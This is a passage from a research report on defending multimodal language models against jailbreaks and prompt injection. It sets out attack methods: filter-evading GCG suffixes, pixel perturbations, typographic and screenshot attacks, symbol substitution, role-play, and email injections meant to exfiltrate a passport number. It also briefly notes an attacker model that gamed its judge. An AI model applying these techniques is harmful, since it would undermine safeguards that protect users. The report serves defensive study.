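Yin and colleagues describe GCG suffixes as non-word noise and contrast them with AutoDAN, which inserts natural text. The difference matters because a cheap program can spot the noise before the request reaches the model. A small language model reads the prompt and reports how surprising it finds each token. The usual summary is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is:

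$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

If tokens have a typical probability of 0.1 in an ordinary sentence and 0.0001 in an optimised suffix, the sentence has a perplexity of 10 and the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. Any threshold between those values would separate them.

In practice there are complications. Suppose an attacker puts that suffix, 20 tokens long, after 80 tokens of ordinary text. The perplexity of the whole prompt is then only about 40, so the filter has to check short stretches separately. Checking short stretches brings false alarms, since users also paste in program code, serial numbers and badly scanned text. An attacker who knows about the filter can add a second term to the search that rewards likely tokens:

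$$\min_{s} \; \mathcal{L}_{att}(s) - \mu \log p(s \mid x_{txt})$$

A larger $\mu$ makes the suffixes more readable but leaves fewer strings to choose from, so the attack should become weaker or take longer to find.

A filter most reliably removes the nonsense strings that GCG produces in training, and the text attacks that get through read like something a person might have written. A developer whose product always runs behind such a filter gains little direct protection from training on nonsense suffixes, and would do better to use some of that computation to train on fluent attacks. If the developer also releases the weights, attackers can run the model without the filter, and nonsense suffixes become realistic again.

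Images have no equally simple equivalent. Software can read the words in a typographic attack and check them like typed text, but a photograph with faint noise looks much like one taken with a cheap camera in poor light.

### What the attacker is after

Real attackers want an answer they can use, but a compliant opening often doesn't lead to one. Li, Cao and colleagues scored attacks in two ways, by checking for refusal phrases and by asking GPT-4 whether the answer was harmful. A typographic attack on InstructBLIP avoided refusal phrases for 68.5% of MM-SafetyBench requests, but GPT-4 judged only 30.5% of the answers harmful. Most of the other answers without refusal phrases were presumably evasive, confused or off topic. Schaeffer and colleagues came closer to a real attacker's aim by requiring answers to be "harmful-yet-helpful", meaning they would help someone carry out the harmful plan.

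In training, simulating only attacks that target the opening of the model's response is mostly a safe simplification, but it leaves out attacks that get harmful content without a compliant opening, for instance by having the model put it in a story.

The requests are also simplified. Lu and colleagues list several aims an attacker might have, including extracting sensitive information and producing deceptive content or harmful instructions, but their training represents all of them with 520 blunt questions and one kind of target. A real attacker would probably avoid the phrasing most likely to be refused. Learning to refuse harmful requests does little when the attacker isn't the user, as with Bailey and colleagues' images that made a model print a malicious link.

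### Whether training on unlike attacks still protects

Weng and colleagues provide the closest thing to a clean measurement of protection. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary DPO and with DPO on perturbed images, using the same data, learning rate and number of passes. The only difference was the simulated attack, so subtracting one success rate from the other gives the quantity defined at the start of the section:

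| Attack in the test | Ordinary DPO | DPO on perturbed images | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate optimised image for each request | 33.0% | 8.5% | 24.5 points |
| One optimised image for all requests | 12.0% | 7.5% | 4.5 points |
| Typographic and generated pictures | 8.8% | 3.4% | 5.4 points |
| Text jailbreaks paired with ordinary images | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.5 points |

Protection is greatest against the attack the training simulated, moderate against other attacks through the image, and close to zero against attacks in the text. On LLaVA-1.6, text jailbreaks fell by more points, but that was still the smallest proportional drop of the four. Resemblance to the simulated attack seems to matter, at least in whether the attack comes through the image or the text.

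In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training Bunny on perturbed images alone also made text jailbreaks less successful. It cut average success across five attacks to 7%, and three of those attacks are text jailbreaks. Before training, the success rates of those three added up to 76 points. Afterwards the rates for all five added up to only about 35, so the text jailbreaks must have lost at least half their success. There was no run with the refusals alone, but a run with only a weak suffix search brought no improvement, which suggests that the refusals weren't responsible.

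SafeMLLM stopped every typographic attack, the clearest case of simulated attacks protecting a model against real ones they do not resemble. Adversarial training of the language model alone was less reliable. With R2D2, which trains on real suffixes, typographic attacks still succeeded 26% of the time on average. CAT, which perturbs the embeddings of the request, lowered the success rate from 34% to 2% on the smaller InstructBLIP but raised it from 22% to 28% on the smaller MiniGPT-4. Yin and colleagues attribute this to both methods placing their harmful content mainly in text.

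It's unclear how much of SafeMLLM's result comes from its simulated attacks. VLGuard, which uses none, also cut the success rate of typographic attacks to 1% on average for the two LLaVA models. Learning to refuse harmful content in pictures may be enough against an attack that does nothing to hide the content once the model has read it. SafeMLLM's result is more surprising than VLGuard's because its refusal examples contain no pictures, but the published experiments don't include a run with the same 100 requests and refusals and no perturbation. That run would take less than the few hours needed for the full training, and would be worth including in any reproduction of the method.

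Training on simulated attacks can help even against real attacks that differ from them, plausibly because every training example contains a harmful request that the model can understand, along with something that pushes it towards compliance. If different attacks push in the same way inside the model, learning to withstand one would help it withstand the others. Schaeffer and colleagues list it as an open question whether image and text attacks exploit the same internal circuits. If this explanation is right, protection should fail when an attack hides the harm itself, because a model that mistakes a harmful request for an innocent one has no reason to refuse.

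### When the assumed attacker isn't the simulated one

Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can use only the model's public interface, but they train with PGD and GCG attacks, which need gradients that such an attacker can't compute on the target model.

Developers have the model's gradients, so it is reasonable for them to use gradients to simulate attacks. But someone limited to the public interface is unlikely to try guessing pixel values. They are much more likely to write the request into a picture or copy a jailbreak prompt from the internet, and neither is a small perturbation or a nonsense suffix.

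On LLaVA-1.5, E²AT reduced the success rate of copied-text jailbreaks from 64% to 0% for those built on logical framing and from 25% to 1% for persuasive ones. Typographic attacks, which take this attacker the least effort, were the most successful after E²AT training, at 18%, while VLGuard stopped all of them. The results vary by model. E²AT reduced the success rate of typographic attacks from 42% to 0% on Bunny and from 32% to 14% on mPLUG-Owl2, where Robust CLIP's method reached 4%.

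Li, Cao and colleagues later attacked models trained with this method. Their attacker has only the access that Lu and colleagues assume, and keeps the perturbation within 8/255, the same budget as in the training. The attack succeeded 26.4% of the time on LLaVA, 27.1% on MiniGPT-4 and 23.8% on InstructBLIP. The training clearly helped, since the attack had succeeded about 80% of the time on undefended LLaVA. But with VLGuard the rates were 18.4%, 26.7% and 25.5%, which is lower on average. The two defences use different data, so this is not a controlled comparison like the one Weng and colleagues' results allow. It does suggest that matching the size of the perturbation matters little when the underlying picture also carries part of the attack. Lu and colleagues perturbed ImageNet photographs unrelated to the requests, whereas an attacker can choose a related picture.

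## Comparison with attacks found by external red-teaming

Most people who attack a multimodal model from outside do not compute their attacks. How well simulated attacks prepare a model for these people depends on how much the simulated attacks have in common with theirs.

### What testers found in GPT-4V

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) is a detailed, though now old, public account of external red-teaming. It describes the checks on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, and thanks 25 outside testers by name.

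The testers found that symbols could get past refusals that words did not. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but a less familiar name or the group's symbol sometimes worked. It sometimes wrote a song or poem praising a hate figure when given the person's picture without a name. It could also explain the historical meaning of the Templar cross but didn't recognize that hate groups in the United States had adopted it. That last failure came from not recognizing what the symbol meant, rather than from an input that overpowered a refusal.

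OpenAI's own staff tried two other kinds of attack. They converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, which filters for typed text can't read. They also took harmful questions from the earlier GPT-4 tests and replaced up to two words in each with pictures, so that a knife might stand for "kill". The picture and the remaining text can each be harmless alone, so a filter that checks them separately can miss the request.

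The launch version refused every request in a set of screenshots, but it was tested together with a separate refusal system, so the result doesn't show how the model would have done alone. OpenAI also used text-recognition software to extract text from uploaded images, then checked that text for harmful content.

Much of what the testers reported had little to do with jailbreaks. When they showed the model several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. It sometimes confused left and right in medical scans and misidentified drugs from their chemical structures. A search for inputs that produce harmful answers would not target these problems. The system card reports no test with optimised pixels, although its passage on image jailbreaks cites an early version of the paper in which Qi and colleagues made their universal image.

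The other common approach uses context and role-play, and it works with or without an image. An attacker may present the request as research for a novel, or split it into parts that each look harmless.

### Why a perturbation budget doesn't cover these attacks

An image perturbation changes the pixels but not the meaning of the picture. Every image within 8/255 of a photograph of a knife, for example, is still a photograph of that knife. The attacks on GPT-4V express a harmful meaning in a new form, and the size of the pixel change is irrelevant. Inverting the colours of a screenshot of a request in black letters on white changes nearly every pixel value by 255, about 32 times the usual budget of 8, but the request still reads the same.

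The two sets of attacks can be written side by side:

$$\mathcal{S}_{pixel} = \{x' : \|x' - x_{img}\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \mathcal{S}_{meaning} = \{(x', t') : \text{a person would read the pair as request } r\}$$

PGD can keep an image within the budget because clipping returns any image to the nearest allowed one. It can't keep an image's meaning in the same way, because nobody has a formula for the nearest image that still means "knife". Removing the budget doesn't solve the problem. An unlimited search could in principle arrive at a legible sentence, but it follows the gradient, which usually leads to noise or odd shapes first.

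A developer can still combine the two by starting the pixel search from an image that already contains part of the request. ADPO does this to some extent, because some of its base images are typographic. Its pixel search can strengthen the typographic attack, but it can't produce a new way of expressing the request.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The best evidence on what determined attackers can do comes from text attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published attacks on twelve language model defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

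All of the attacks follow the same cycle: propose an input, score the model's response, keep the best attempts and revise them. The researchers used four versions of this cycle. One was GCG. In another, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, using feedback from a critic. In the third, reinforcement learning trained an attacker model, which had also received a description of the defence. The fourth was a competition between people. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work:

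| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model may trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tunes the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes the model | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
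| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tunes the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter inputs or outputs | Search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

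These figures aren't a ranking of the defences, because the researchers tested each defence on its original benchmark where they could. None of the tests used images, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten defences address prompt injection, where the attacker isn't the user.

The three fine-tuned models matter most to a developer who trains on simulated attacks. Nasr and colleagues classify all three as defences trained on adversarial examples prepared in advance. Only 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign, one of the three, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on fixed or weak attacks fails once the attacker adapts. In their view, adversarial training has produced real robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds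 of attack it searches for.

Circuit Breakers fits awkwardly in that group because it was proposed as an alternative to adversarial training. It trains on examples of harmful answers, with no simulated attacker, and disrupts the model's internal activity when the model starts to produce harmful content. Its failure on every request is a serious warning about how defences are tested, but it is weaker evidence about training on attacks than the grouping suggests.

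SafeMLLM, ADPO and E²AT all search for new attacks as the model changes, which is the kind of training the study considers more promising. But the support it cites comes from older work on image classifiers, and one of the twelve defences is a counterexample. Data Sentinel fine-tunes its detector with a min-max objective, which is meant to prepare it for attackers who adapt, yet the study's attack got past it in every case by redefining the task in plain language. This shows that a min-max objective doesn't guarantee robustness, though not that SafeMLLM would fail too, because Data Sentinel detects prompt injections and doesn't train a model to refuse. Still, an attacker who tells the model a story is using an attack outside the set that SafeMLLM trained on.

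### Five hundred people and one automated search

In the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. They wrote text that an AI agent would come across while using a tool, watched what the agent did, and tried again. Shorter attacks scored more points, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked.

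In 29 scenarios, Nasr and colleagues could compare people directly with the automated search. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each. The participants succeeded in all of them, but this counts a scenario as broken if anyone at all broke it. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

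so a pool of fairly weak attackers can look unbeatable. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. In most of the defended challenges, fewer than one submission in ten worked.

The comparison also put the search at a slight disadvantage, because it had only one run per scenario, without restarts. The researchers think several runs would have improved its results considerably. But participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so 75% may understate what the best participant could do.

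A company that hires one tester for a week should expect something closer to the individual results, but the pooled results are more relevant to a company that releases a chatbot to millions of people, because one user's successful attack can spread to the others within hours.

The automated search tried encodings, other languages, and text disguised as system messages. The researchers noticed no strategy that was entirely new to the literature or the internet, though they say they judged this only at a glance. This suggests that automated search is currently better at applying known ideas persistently than at finding new ones.

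### What each source is good for

The table compares the two sources, using costs and times from the methods and tests in this report:

| | Simulated perturbations and suffixes | External red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About four hours on one A100 for a full SafeMLLM run | $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, plus the organisers' time |
| Speed | Minutes per attack | Days to weeks per round |
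| Coverage | A thorough search of a narrow, defined set | Anything people think of, with no measure of what they missed |
| Repeatability | The same code and settings can repeat the search | A finding can be replayed, but the search can't |
| Use in training | New attacks at every update | Fewer and more varied examples, fixed when someone records them |

Simulation has one advantage that no number of testers could match, which is finding pixel attacks. In the earlier example of a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifts of size $\epsilon$ add up to $\epsilon m n$ when a gradient supplies the directions. Someone who guesses the directions gets about half of them wrong, and most of the effect cancels out. If the weights are similar in size, what remains is typically about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is smaller by a factor of

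$$\frac{\epsilon m n}{\epsilon m \sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{338{,}688} \approx 582$$

for a LLaVA-1.5 image. Nasr and colleagues make the same point from experience. Against image classifiers, simple algorithms broke defences far more effectively than people could, while expert people still routinely outperform algorithms against language models. A multimodal model has both weaknesses. If a team of testers finds no successful noise attack, that tells the developer almost nothing about whether one exists.

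Simulated attacks can also be produced in larger numbers. SafeMLLM uses 1,000 attacked examples in a run, each aimed at the model's weights at that point in training. The competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON, all against fixed systems. The competition's attacks are numerous enough to reveal a pattern, but a model trained directly on them may learn little beyond their wording.

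A tester's finding is more valuable when it reveals a mechanism. For example, the discovery that an attack works with a hate group's symbol but not with its name suggests a whole class of tests with other symbols. Human testers also notice when an answer is harmful in a way the developer's judge wasn't told to look for.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that testing should prioritize what real attackers might do and cover the whole product, including its ability to detect and ban malicious users. By that standard, pixel attacks would rank high for a model with open weights, but screenshots and role-play would come first for a closed chatbot, since few jailbreak images transfer to models that the attacker can't inspect.

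### Automating attacks that carry meaning

Some methods simulate large numbers of attacks that a person could have devised. OpenAI had a simple version by 2023. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each text question, the developers replaced them with pictures from the web, and people removed poor substitutions. Training on the results and on other image data raised refusals of requests for illicit advice to 97.2% in internal tests. The method got no feedback from the target model, so it produced the same attacks even as the model changed.

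IDEATOR, a method that researchers first published in 2024, adds the feedback. One multimodal model plays the attacker. It writes a prompt and a description of a picture, and an image generator draws the picture. The attacker then sees the target's answer and revises both. If $\pi$ is the attacker model, $r$ the harmful request and $J$ a judge's score for the answer $y$, an attacker of this kind tries to achieve

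$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_{img},\, x_{txt}) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid r)}\big[J(r, y)\big], \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{img}, x_{txt})$$

This method doesn't require the attacked model's gradients, so it also works on commercial models. It targets the whole answer, whereas PGD and GCG usually target a compliant opening.

Such an attacker can exploit the judge instead of the target. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to repeat the target phrase many times, because a language model tends to echo recent text in its input. This raised the score but revealed little about the defence. Generated images add another risk because they may drift from the original request. The target then gives a harmless answer to a harmless question, and a judge that misses the change counts it as a successful attack. The human review in OpenAI's method guarded against this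 drift.

The compute required is the main obstacle to using these attacks in an inner loop. In Nasr and colleagues' text experiments, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. At 50 queries per attack, a run with SafeMLLM's 1,000 attacked examples would require generating and judging 50,000 full answers, many of which would also need a generated picture. A developer could instead refresh a pool of such attacks every few hundred updates, much as R2D2 does with suffixes, and use perturbation search, which takes less compute, in between.

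Attackers that adapt to the target seem to be worth the extra resources they require. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated framework called HackAgent to test three recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise themselves in response to the model's answers.

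### How Google trained Gemini on automated attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of a developer training a commercial model on attacks against it. It covers prompt injection in text. In a typical test, the attacker sends an email meant to make Gemini pass on the user's passport number.

The team at Google DeepMind found the first successful injections by hand. They soon stopped relying on this because the model's answers varied between tries and new versions arrived too quickly for people to keep up. They built three automated attacks instead. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, use a language model to write and revise readable injections. TAP uses only the target's output, while Actor-Critic also uses the probability of the answer the attacker wants. The third, Beam Search, adds random tokens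 to an injection and keeps those that raise that probability. It resembles GCG but needs no gradients. Creating a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

The team produced training data with a fourth method, which rewrites successful injections for new situations and can generate many thousands. They inserted these into invented conversations and paired each one with a safe response. To get those responses, they ran the model with an added warning about private data and kept the answers in which it ignored the injection. They then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the pairs and trained it further with reinforcement learning.

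When they replayed 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then ran the attacks afresh against the new model. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not through the calendar tool:

| Attack | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
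| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but very unevenly. Random-token attacks almost stopped working, even through a tool that was absent from training. Readable attacks still succeeded much more often, and TAP's success rate through the calendar hardly fell. A developer who had tested only random-token attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

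The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5, being more capable, was also better at following well-written injections, which would hide some of the training's benefit. Beam Search may also have failed partly because the signal it used to guide its search was less useful on the new model, as can happen with PGD.

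"Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections" reports that the training caused no noticeable loss of ordinary ability and worked better with a second defence, a warning not to reveal private data. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the success rate of TAP attacks through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that protection came from the warning, since the rate was 10.8% with the same warning on Gemini 2.0. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want the model to share private data.

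### What developers do with outside findings

Developers can train models directly on testers' conversations. OpenAI used examples from its red-teaming, each reviewed by staff, to teach GPT-4V not to judge people's character from a photograph. The trained model refused all such requests in internal tests. OpenAI described this result as conservative because some questions about people in pictures are harmless.

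OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using GPT-Red, an automated agent that attacks the model, for adversarial training against prompt injection. OpenAI also tests new models on jailbreaks saved from earlier rounds of testing. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts come from an attacker that produced none of the training data. A multi-turn test also uses held-out attackers, which adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

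Separating the attackers in this way is sensible because external tests can show different progress. On OpenAI's own automated tests of injections hidden in outside content, failures fell from 3.77% of queries with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra, a factor of 18. Gray Swan, a security company, tested both models on 1,810 selected attacks from its own collection. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The tests count different things, so the factors aren't strictly comparable. Still, if some of the training were specific to OpenAI's own attacks, one would expect a larger gain on those attacks.

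In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate to that point on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

Outside testers sometimes find that a refusal is missing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early version with its separate biological filters switched off. The model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening on one benchmark, although earlier models had refused in the same conditions. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request on the task, well before the public release on 17 November. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio found this problem without any optimisation, and a developer who measured only how much an attack raises the success rate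 could have missed it.

Published accounts give less detail about images. The vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card describes tests that combine disallowed requests with pictures, and OpenAI reports that the model generally did better than its predecessor. That section doesn't mention optimised images, and the jailbreak section doesn't mention images at all. OpenAI may well test optimised images privately, but someone deciding whether to rely on the model can't tell from those sections whether it would resist a perturbed image, or whether its adversarial training included any.
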